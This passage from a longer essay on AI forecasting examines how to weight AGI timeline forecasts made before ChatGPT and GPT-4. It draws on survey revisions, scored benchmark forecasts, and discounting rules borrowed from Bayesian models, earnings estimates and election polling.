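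The first change she listed was to the milestone. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, because AI could then speed up its own development and reach the rest quickly. A smaller model with cheaper training might meet this easier target. Some of the ten-year revision therefore came from rethinking what would be transformative, so applying all of it to a forecast with a fixed definition, such as HLMI, would move that forecast too far.

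Another correction fixed an error in the original forecast and had little to do with events since 2020. Cotra had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought that year. She had assumed that the amount would double every two and a half years, so the error was equivalent to about eight years of falling prices. Correcting it moved the final date by less than that, because her projection also included rising spending and improving algorithms.

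Updating a forecast one input at a time can still miss the input that was most wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's projections of spending and hardware prices held up well, but that her estimate of algorithmic progress, 30% a year, was far below the actual 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient and the second 243 times. Cotra had warned in the report that she had spent the least time on this part. In 2022 she did allow for research speeding up as investment grew, but listed this below the easier milestone and cheaper training.

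Revising only a few points on a curve can also give it an odd shape. Cotra's new probabilities were 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Readers pointed out that the probability therefore rose by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only 1 point a year. She replied that companies could not keep increasing their spending so fast indefinitely, which explains a slowdown but not why it would be so sharp in 2040.

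The AI Futures Project routinely updates the inputs to its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had revised his estimate of how quickly the length of coding tasks AI can handle doubles, from every 5.5 months to every 4. He had also lowered the length required for full automation, from tasks that would take a person three years to tasks that would take one year. On a plain exponential trend with a 4-month doubling time, the lower requirement saves 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. A reader who accepts only the faster trend can apply that revision alone.

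The group's August update includes a simple formula that shows how much a forecast can depend on one number. In the formula, U is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and U − 1 is assumed to double at a steady rate until U reaches 20, the level for full automation. Kokotajlo estimated that U was currently 2 and that the doubling time was five months. U − 1 would then need 4.2 doublings to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

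METR's finding suggests a much higher starting point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace of progress. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must be multiplying labour by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate of the labour multiplier to roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

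If we change only U, setting it to 10 in November 2026, the formula requires just 1.1 more doublings and the date moves by 13 months, to April 2027. That date is only an illustration, because Cotra's figure of 10 is for research labour in general rather than coding, and she calls it very uncertain.

### Asking the forecasters again

Most old forecasts have no inputs to replace. A survey respondent who wrote "2060" gave only a date, so only that respondent can update it properly. A repeat survey would have to find the same people, use the same definition, and get enough replies. Those replies also couldn't come mainly from people who had changed their minds.

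People who answer twice also have a reputation to protect. Cotra wrote in 2022 that a big revision makes one's earlier view look less reasonable, which gives forecasters a reason to revise too little. She also had reasons to shorten her timelines too much, because most of the people around her already expected AI soon and shorter timelines made her career choices look better. She couldn't tell which bias was stronger. An organiser could reduce the first bias by asking for a new forecast before reminding people of their old one, but this wouldn't reduce the second.

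Even a partial repeat of the survey would be useful. If 100 of the 738 people in the 2022 ESPAI answered the same question again, we could calculate the ratio of each person's new wait to their old one. We could then see how many people had not changed their forecasts, and a few follow-up questions could establish whether they disagreed or hadn't been paying attention. We would need to know this before applying a revision to the other 638 forecasts. The ratios would need careful handling, because chance alone can shift a small panel's dates by many years.

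Asking the same forecasters again today can't show what they would have said in April 2023. They have since seen several more generations of models, and few could say how much of their revision is due to ChatGPT or GPT-4. This doesn't matter if the goal is the best current estimate of when AGI will arrive.

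## Keeping old forecasts as a record of earlier views

The XPT is worth keeping even for someone who gives it no weight in a 2026 estimate of when AGI will arrive. Written forecasts are the best evidence of what people expected in 2022, and anyone deciding whom to listen to now needs to know how those expectations turned out.

### Hindsight bias

Written forecasts record earlier views more reliably than memory does. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. He told some readers nothing about the outcome and told others that one of the four had occurred, varying which. Everyone then used the account to estimate how likely each outcome had been. Readers who had been told an outcome gave it a higher probability than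 readers who had been told nothing. The same thing happened when Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome.

In another study that year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the students to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

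Because of hindsight bias, a researcher who says in 2026 that they saw ChatGPT coming may be sincere but wrong. Admissions of surprise are more credible because they go against this bias. In 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee that ChatGPT and similar systems had surprised him and many others.

Hindsight can also make us judge forecasters too harshly. Once something has happened, a forecast of 10% looks careless, even though one in ten events given that probability should happen. We can learn little about a forecaster from a single forecast, so we need many to score them fairly.

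### The XPT questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Four were about AI performance: the best scores on MATH (problems from high-school competitions), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the date when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group of forecasters assigned to each actual result.

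| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results averaged 3.7 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 2.2 for the experts. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they aren't independent, since language models' general improvement at reasoning probably contributed to all four. If we treat them as a single event and use the average probabilities, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1.

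The climate technology forecasts are another reason not to read too much into the experts' lead. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which helped their scores on AI but hurt them on climate. Some of their success with AI may come from general optimism about the technologies they work on.

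Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule does well on such questions, but it would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

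The medians of the participants' forecasts were roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but they did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. This is a weak test for AGI timelines, because it concerned the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, it gives no support for putting more weight on the AGI dates of the XPT forecasters who have scored best so far.

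More of the questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the surprise will be 6.6 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. If he hasn't, it will be close to zero for both groups, and the scores will hardly distinguish them.

### Task forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys

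The ESPAI asks researchers about specific tasks as well as HLMI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 and 2022 answers with what AI could do about a year after the second survey. He counted nine tasks that AI had mastered by then:

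| Task | Achieved | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020.5 | 2025 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer factual questions that are easy to look up | 2022 | 2021 | 2026.5 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
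| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

AI did all nine tasks before the median date forecast in the 2022 survey. For eight of them, respondents had thought there was less than a 10% chance of this happening so soon. Three of the tasks had already been done when they answered, which might have confused people who assumed a survey would only ask about the future. But ChatGPT did five more within months, and respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

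Alexander also notes that none of the 2022 forecasts had proved too early, but none could have, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024. The 10% dates are a better test. If the researchers had been well calibrated, AI should have beaten those dates for about three of the 29 tasks still open, and it had already beaten at least five. Since a single chatbot accounts for most of these, the evidence for a general bias is weaker than "eight out of nine" suggests.

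The older survey was much more accurate on these nine tasks. Its dates missed by an average of 2.2 years and the 2022 dates by 5.7, even though the later respondents had seen GPT-3 and PaLM. But choosing only tasks that AI had already done favours the survey with earlier dates. The 2016 respondents also expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, and it had done neither when Alexander wrote. They also did worse on mathematics, predicting that AI would prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, while the 2022 respondents said 2037.

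One explanation for the 2016 survey's success is that researchers tend to give the same waiting time whenever someone asks. If everyone had done this, every date would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but Alexander found that the median task moved three. A respondent who said "seven years" out of habit both times would have been exactly right about history essays in 2016 and six years late in 2022.

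### Whether forecasters learned from their mistakes

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper concluded on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that progress in language models had surprised the experts, as press coverage of ChatGPT suggested. Their clearest evidence came from a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021, in which superforecasters predicted the best benchmark scores for June 2022. The forecasters expected 57% on MMLU, and the best model scored 68%. On MATH, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

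Steinhardt's own expectations for MATH had been even lower. In mid-2022 he published new forecasts for July 2023, this time as full probability distributions. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, both close to the middle. He had corrected his underestimate before ChatGPT came out, presumably because he had written down a forecast and seen it fail. Two questions are not many, but his experience shows that a scored forecast can help its author correct mistakes in a way that a vague recollection cannot.

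Cotra and Piper also discuss the XPT's forecasts of training costs. Both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra thought the largest would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A commenter who had looked through the tournament's report found that the experts started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion. A record of only the final answers would not show that discussion apparently made the experts' forecasts worse.

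The Forecasting Research Institute can now measure learning more directly with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. In the first round, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. It repeated the question about nine months later, in April and May 2026.

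The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New recruits can't explain the change, since these are the same people. But while 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one point, 11% lowered it by that much. Some of those changes must reflect people's uncertainty about how to use the scale, as well as what they had learned about AI.

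The superforecasters no longer look like the slow group they were in 2022. In the same round, they gave 2047 as their median date for AGI, provided that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists. The experts said 2050. Someone who discounts superforecasters today because of the XPT's 2081 is relying on a view that they, as a group, may no longer hold. (The two definitions of AGI differ, so the gap between 2081 and 2047 doesn't measure how far they moved.)

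### Forecasts made after GPT-4

In December 2024, the fourth ESPAI asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

An OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a version for the proof checker Lean, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The researchers had made their forecasts 21 months after GPT-4's release and 21 months before the proof, but their median forecast was about 28 years too late.

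Other groups gave earlier dates, but these were still too late. On Metaculus, 17 forecasters expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in December 2035. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one or helping substantially by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. OpenAI set its system to work on all six remaining problems, but its researcher Noam Brown said afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

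The exact wording of a question affects how these forecasts score. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so a forecast that was wrong about when AI would solve the problem could still turn out to be correct under the question's terms. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes a controversy involving two mathematicians who had worked on closely related problems using AI tools, including OpenAI's. OpenAI can't rule out that data from that use helped to improve its models, so people may disagree about whether the system worked independently.

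A forecast of who will solve a problem also can't be used as a forecast of when it will be solved. Before the start of 2025, 225 forecasters on Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* gave a 40% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem. Someone who expected both people and AI to take decades could have given the same answer, so the forecast isn't necessarily more optimistic than the ESPAI, although it sounds far more so.

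Mathematics might be a special case, so Todd also scored forecasts on other subjects, including those he made as a member of LEAP. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
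|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

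Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were higher than most people's. Even the optimists in LEAP underestimated progress in programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts are striking because they went wrong over such a short period. In April and May 2026, the panel gave medians of 3 to 4 hours for the end of that year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

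Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did so less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Many readers had accused his 2025 article of accepting those leaders' hype, but after revisiting it he thinks he too underestimated progress. He also reports that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster could therefore have been wrong to expect weak benchmark scores but right to expect a largely unchanged economy, and an AGI date can depend on either expectation.

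Scoring forecasts before their deadlines tends to exaggerate how often forecasters underestimated progress. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already be proven too low, but usually not too high. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may still turn out to be an overestimate. Early scoring affects the number of misses more than their size. A forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was far too low whatever happened in the last three months of the year.

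There is also good evidence that some post-release forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited by AI Digest, predicted AI results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a set of machine-learning research tasks. They overestimated AI on one programming benchmark (88% forecast against 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on cybersecurity problems (62% against 82%) and simple computer use (60% against 72.6%). Their largest miss was on the total revenue of three companies, which they expected to be $16 billion but was $30.4 billion.

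These respondents differed from the typical AI researcher. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and many probably followed AI news closely, since they came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Within the group, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner. As in the XPT, short-run accuracy did not clearly show whose long-run view was better.

The FrontierMath forecasts show that the date of a forecast can matter less than who made it. AI Digest's respondents answered around the start of 2025 and expected 40% by the end of that year. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. LEAP's forecasters gave lower numbers for a target date a year later, and their forecast was worse even though they had at least half a year more evidence.

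The same survey comes close to a natural experiment on whether seeing a new release improves forecasts. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts*, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was still open. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Those who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts, which were much closer to the eventual 40.7%.

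Both groups answered the same question about the same date, so this comparison is unusually fair, although late respondents may have differed from early ones. The question was also easy for post-release forecasters, because the new model had already been scored on that benchmark, and nobody who had seen its 24% would forecast a lower score for a year later. GPT-4's release gave researchers no comparable starting point for forecasts about a Millennium problem, let alone AGI.

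No comparison of AGI forecasts made before and after ChatGPT or GPT-4 is as clean. The XPT asked people in 2022 about results up to three years away, while LEAP asked a different panel about harder benchmarks, often over shorter periods. LEAP's forecasts could be more accurate because the panel had better information or less time to be wrong, or less accurate because the questions were harder. So we can't tell from this evidence how much GPT-4 improved people's forecasts. But people who knew about GPT-4 still tended to underestimate progress, at least on mathematics, programming and revenue.

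If the newer forecasts are also too late, the late dates from 2022 are no more credible. An old date of 2081 is probably even further off, and the best estimate may be earlier than both the old and new dates. The finding is more favourable to old forecasts that were already early, such as Cotra's 2040. If many people who had seen GPT-4 still underestimated the pace of progress, then predating GPT-4 is weak evidence against Cotra's forecast.

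### Two forecasts from the same person

Keeping old forecasts on file makes it easy to count someone twice. Suppose one forecaster said 2060 in 2022 and 2044 in 2023, and another answered only in 2023 and said 2036. The mean of all three dates is about 2047, but the mean of each person's latest date is 2040. The first calculation counts one forecaster twice and includes a date they have since revised.

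If people revised their forecasts perfectly, the old one would add nothing, because the new one would already contain everything worth keeping from it. In symbols,

P(AGI by year t | old forecast, new forecast) = P(AGI by year t | new forecast).

The normal practice is therefore to keep only each person's latest forecast. This matters more when many of the same people answered both surveys. According to Alexander, only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents to the 2022 ESPAI had also answered in 2016, so pooling those two surveys would count few people twice. Pooling Samotsvety's two polls, however, would count most of the group twice.

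But people don't revise perfectly, and averaging in a second answer can cancel some of the random error in the first. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked them without warning to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The gain was about a tenth of what another person's answer would have added when the second guess came immediately, and about a third when it came three weeks later.

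Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) got a similar benefit without the wait. They asked people to date historical events, then told some of them to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again. Averaging the two dates improved accuracy more for these people than for those who had just answered twice. The gain was about half of what they would have got from averaging with someone else's answer.

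In both studies, the first guess had not gone out of date by the time of the second. An AGI forecast from before ChatGPT may have. Suppose the chance errors in a person's old and new forecasts have the same standard deviation, s, and a correlation of ρ, and the old forecast is also d years too late because of news the person hadn't seen. The best weight on the old forecast is then

w = s²(1 − ρ) / [d² + 2s²(1 − ρ)].

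If the old forecast isn't missing any news, d is zero and its best weight is 50%, whatever the correlation. If the typical error s is 15 years and the correlation ρ is 0.8, averaging the two forecasts reduces the typical error to 14.2 years. If the old forecast is also 13 years too late, its best weight falls to 17%, which reduces the typical error only to 14.7 years. A plain average would then have a typical error of 15.6 years, compared with 15 if the old forecast were ignored.

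With these inputs, a plain average of a person's old and new forecasts helps only if the news missing from the old one would have shifted it by less than about 9.5 years. Averaging therefore makes sense for answers given a few weeks apart with no important release in between. For someone who answered in 2022 and again in 2026, the latest forecast alone is usually better, and the old one is more useful for checking how far their view has moved.

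## Rules based on events and rules based on age

Many people's latest AGI forecast is from 2022, so keeping only each person's latest forecast still leaves many old ones. A calendar-based rule discounts forecasts by their age, while an event-based rule discounts them by what has happened since they were made. The two rules can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders.

### One formula for both rules

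Suppose a fresh forecast of the AGI date has an error variance of s². Ordinary news, such as new papers and changes in chip prices, adds q to that variance every year. Each capability shock after the forecast adds a further J. The variance is then

v = s² + q × age + J × (number of shocks since).

If forecasters' errors are independent, weighting each forecast by 1/v gives the average with the smallest expected error. An old forecast therefore gets s²/v times the weight of a fresh one. Setting J to zero gives a rule based only on age, and setting q to zero gives one based only on events.

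The table uses s² = 225 (a typical error of 15 years), q = 10 a year and J = 169 (the square of the ESPAI's 13-year shift). The last column shows a common kind of calendar rule, which halves a forecast's weight every year.

| Forecast | Error variance | Weight from the formula | Weight with a one-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| Six months old, one shock since | 399 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
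| One year old, no shock since | 235 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The formula gives more weight to the older forecast here whenever J is more than half of q, because the two forecasts differ in age by half a year. With q at 10, a shock that moves dates by a little over two years is enough, and a shock of 13 years reduces a forecast's weight as much as 17 years of ordinary ageing.

The value of q is a guess, and past forecasts suggest very different figures. The ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, which implies a q of about 0.2. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved 15 years later in the 14 months from August 2020, which implies a q of about 190. Even with a q of 190, the year-old forecast would get more weight than the six-month-old one (0.54 versus 0.46).

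Adding J for each shock assumes shocks are as likely to push dates later as earlier. If two shocks each move dates 13 years earlier, a forecast that predates both is off by 26 years, so its variance should rise by 676 (26²) instead of 338 (2 × 13²).

A more serious limitation is that these weights apply to single forecasts and don't account for news that a whole group lacked. If 100 old forecasts each get a weight of 0.56 and ten new ones each get 1, the old group has 85% of the total weight. The group formula, which allows for the error that members of a group share, gave the old group 12%. The group formula is the right one for a large survey taken before a release, while the single-forecast weights are better suited to comparing a few individuals who answered at different times.

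Age is a sensible substitute for events when nobody knows when the events happened. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025), a paper on combining forecasts made at different times, shows that if events that make earlier forecasts worthless happen at a constant average rate, the chance that a forecast is still good falls exponentially with its age. A one-year half-life implies one such event about every 17 months. But we know the exact day ChatGPT came out, so there is no need to spread its effect evenly over time.

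### Routine discounts and interventions

The textbook *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models*, by the statisticians West and Harrison, gives a general method for estimating quantities that keep changing, such as the demand for a product. The method handles both gradual and sudden change.

A dynamic model has a current estimate with some variance P. Before taking in the next observation, it raises the variance to

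R = P/δ,

where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. A lower δ makes past data count for less against the new observation. If δ is 0.5 a year, the weight of old data halves every year. The weight of 0.56 in the table is also a discount factor, since 225/0.56 is about 399.

*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) describes how to use discount factors routinely. A model's trend and seasonal pattern, for example, can have different factors, and modellers choose the factors that forecast past data well. By analogy, ChatGPT might justify a low factor for someone's views on language models and a high one for their views on robotics. But most AGI surveys record only a date, and because AGI has not arrived, there are no outcomes to check the factors against.

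When forecasters know about an event whose effects don't yet show in the data, they can lower the discount factor for one period so that the model adapts quickly, then return it to its usual value. J serves the same purpose in the formula above.

Intervention can also be automatic. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) tracks visitors to the Fox News website and tests each new count for signs of a change. If the test finds one, the baseline discount factor, normally between 0.9 and 0.99, drops to 0.1. When the model has plenty of past data, this cuts the weight of those data to about a tenth of what it was.

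*Simultaneous Graphical Dynamic Modeling* (2024) shows how long it can take to find out whether an intervention was right. It compares two models of countries' economic output that differ only in 1990, the year of German reunification, when an intervention lowers the discount factor in one of them. The models started with equal probabilities, and the probability of the model with the intervention at first fell slightly because its forecasts for 1990 were vaguer. Then several European economies weakened in a way the other model hadn't forecast, and by 1994 the model with the intervention had a probability of 99%.

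That took four years of economic data. People who discount AGI forecasts because they predate ChatGPT can check those forecasts against nearer milestones, but not yet against AGI's arrival.

### Analysts' earnings estimates

Financial data companies have used both kinds of rule for years. LSEG's StarMine SmartEstimate, a forecast of company earnings, gives more weight to recent estimates and to analysts who have been accurate, and it leaves some estimates out.

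Refinitiv describes two of its exclusion rules in an example about the online retailer Zalando. X-Age drops estimates more than 120 days old. X-Cluster applies when most of the analysts following a company revise their estimates within a short time. It drops the other analysts' estimates until they submit new ones, on the grounds that something important has probably happened. LSEG still lists both stale and clustered estimates among its exclusions.

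The 120-day limit works partly because large listed companies commonly report results every quarter, so an estimate more than 120 days old usually predates the latest results. The limit is based on age, but it removes estimates made before a known event. AI companies don't release models on such a regular schedule.

In September 2022, 20 of the 24 earnings estimates for FedEx were less than 30 days old, and the mean had fallen by 39.1% in those 30 days (Refinitiv, 2022). The SmartEstimate was $2.89 a share, below the mean of $3.35. A trigger based on how many analysts revise works for bad news like this as well as for good news.

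Such triggers can be strict or loose. *News Flow and Analyst Revisions*, a section of *The Handbook of News Analytics in Finance*, defines a cluster as at least three analysts revising within three trading days. That is only an eighth of the analysts for a company with 24, whereas StarMine requires a majority. Three analysts might have read the same report, so the looser definition is better for finding possible news than for deciding whose estimates to discard.

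LSEG also sells data on these clusters alongside I/B/E/S, its database of analysts' estimates. The data include the date of each cluster, the date it was detected and the average revision. Stockopedia, a Refinitiv customer, says in *About our estimates data* that Refinitiv also reviews every estimate older than 100 days and tries not to keep stale ones. Unlike an automatic cut-off, a review can keep an old estimate that is still the analyst's current view.

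Strict exclusion can also leave too few forecasts for a reliable estimate. Refinitiv warns that a SmartEstimate is less reliable when removing stale data leaves only one or two estimates in it. In April 2023, excluding every AGI forecast made before GPT-4 would have caused the same problem.

Earnings analysts are also paid to keep their estimates current. If an analyst says nothing for weeks after major news, there is reason to suspect that the estimate is out of date. A researcher who filled in a survey once in 2022 had no duty to revise the answer, so silence after ChatGPT is much weaker evidence of a change of mind. X-Cluster would also work poorly on a one-off survey, because it counts revisions and hardly any respondents would submit one.

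### Polls taken before Biden withdrew

On 21 July 2024, President Biden withdrew from the US presidential election, and Vice President Kamala Harris soon became the Democratic candidate. Forecasters had to decide what to do with earlier polls that asked about a hypothetical race between Harris and Donald Trump.

The polling site 538 dropped Harris polls taken before Biden withdrew. Morris (2024) explains in *Harris and Trump are tied in 538's new polling averages* that voters may have thought differently about Harris before she was really running. She did about 3 points better nationally in polls taken after the withdrawal. The site also waited for at least five new polls from at least three pollsters before publishing a state's average, so at first it had averages for only three swing states.

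Nate Silver, 538's founder, who had since left, chose an earlier cut-off. Silver Bulletin's *How the election model handles a candidate swap* says that his model used only polls that began on 28 June or later. That was the day after Biden's debate with Trump, when pollsters started asking about Harris much more often. Silver acknowledged that an earlier date or the day of Biden's withdrawal would also be defensible, but doubted that the choice would matter much because there were already so many new polls.

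The two cut-offs are about three weeks apart, although both forecasters were responding to the same events. New polls arrived so quickly that the difference hardly mattered. But a large survey of AGI forecasts may not be repeated for a year or more, so moving the cut-off by three weeks could remove the only good source.

Excluding the old polls is also easier to justify than excluding old AGI forecasts. The polls about Biden and Trump were about a contest that would never take place, and even the early polls about Harris were about a hypothetical one. ChatGPT changed the evidence about when AGI would arrive, but forecasters were still answering the same question.

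For most events, Silver's model combines the two kinds of rule. It normally uses a year of polls, though the oldest ones mainly help measure the habits of particular pollsters. Landmark events such as debates, party conventions, and candidates joining or leaving the race move the model forward in what he calls political time. A day with a debate counts as a week, because polls typically move about as much after a debate as in a normal week of campaigning.

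In the formula, the debate adds a J equivalent to six extra days of q. In the AGI example, J is equivalent to 17 years of q, so a forecast can lose far more weight from one release than from years of routine news. Silver could base his figure on many past debates, while the AGI figure comes from one pair of surveys.

The polls after the withdrawal might have been misleading as well. Morris warned that Harris's support could be temporarily high, and that enthusiastic Democrats might have become more willing than Republicans to answer surveys. Similarly, forecasts of early AGI might multiply after a popular release because the people most excited by it are the most eager to publish forecasts.

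### Rank instead of age at Metaculus

Metaculus weights forecasts by their order instead of their age. It keeps each person's latest forecast and numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest. The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so new forecasts reduce the relative weight of older ones.

The rule responds to events without anyone having to identify them. Suppose someone makes the newest of 300 forecasts. If five more people join over the next six months, that forecast still has 87% of the weight of the latest one. If a major release instead brings in 60 more people within a week, it has only 19%.

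It responds to the number of forecasts, though, whatever caused them. The roughly 60 newcomers to the weakly general AI question in April 2022 would have had the same effect on older forecasts' weights if a popular podcast had brought them there. How much those weights affected the date would still depend on what the newcomers predicted.

The site now also has a rule based on age, which by default withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. On a question open for 50 years, that would be five years, so a forecast made in October 2022 would have remained in place after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

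### How the rules treat forecasts from 2022

The next table applies the rules on 30 April 2023, almost seven weeks after GPT-4's release. The ESPAI's 13-year shift covers both ChatGPT and GPT-4, so J = 169 is for the two combined. Samotsvety's second poll predates only GPT-4, which is assumed to account for half of the added variance.

| Forecast | Age in days | One-year half-life | 120-day limit | Formula with age and events |
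|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 | 270 | 0.60 | Dropped | 0.56 |
| XPT | 181 | 0.71 | Dropped | 0.56 |
| Samotsvety, second poll | 99 | 0.83 | Kept | 0.72 |

The half-life rule leaves the XPT forecasts with most of their weight, even though they predate both ChatGPT and GPT-4. It gives them clearly more weight than the ESPAI forecasts because they are three months newer. The formula weights the two almost equally because neither group of forecasters had seen ChatGPT.

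StarMine's 120-day limit would have removed both by then, but it doesn't depend on events in AI. The XPT forecasts would have stayed in until the end of February 2023, three months after ChatGPT, and dropped out two weeks before GPT-4. Shortening the half-life wouldn't solve this. A half-life of three months would cut the XPT forecasts to a quarter of their weight by the end of April, but it would cut any other six-month-old forecast by as much, even if nothing important had happened since it was made.

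An event rule avoids this, but somebody has to decide what counts as an event. PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato all came out in April and May 2022. At the end of May, a forecast from March 2022 has a weight of 0.57 if the three releases count as one shock of 13 years, and 0.31 if they count as three such shocks.

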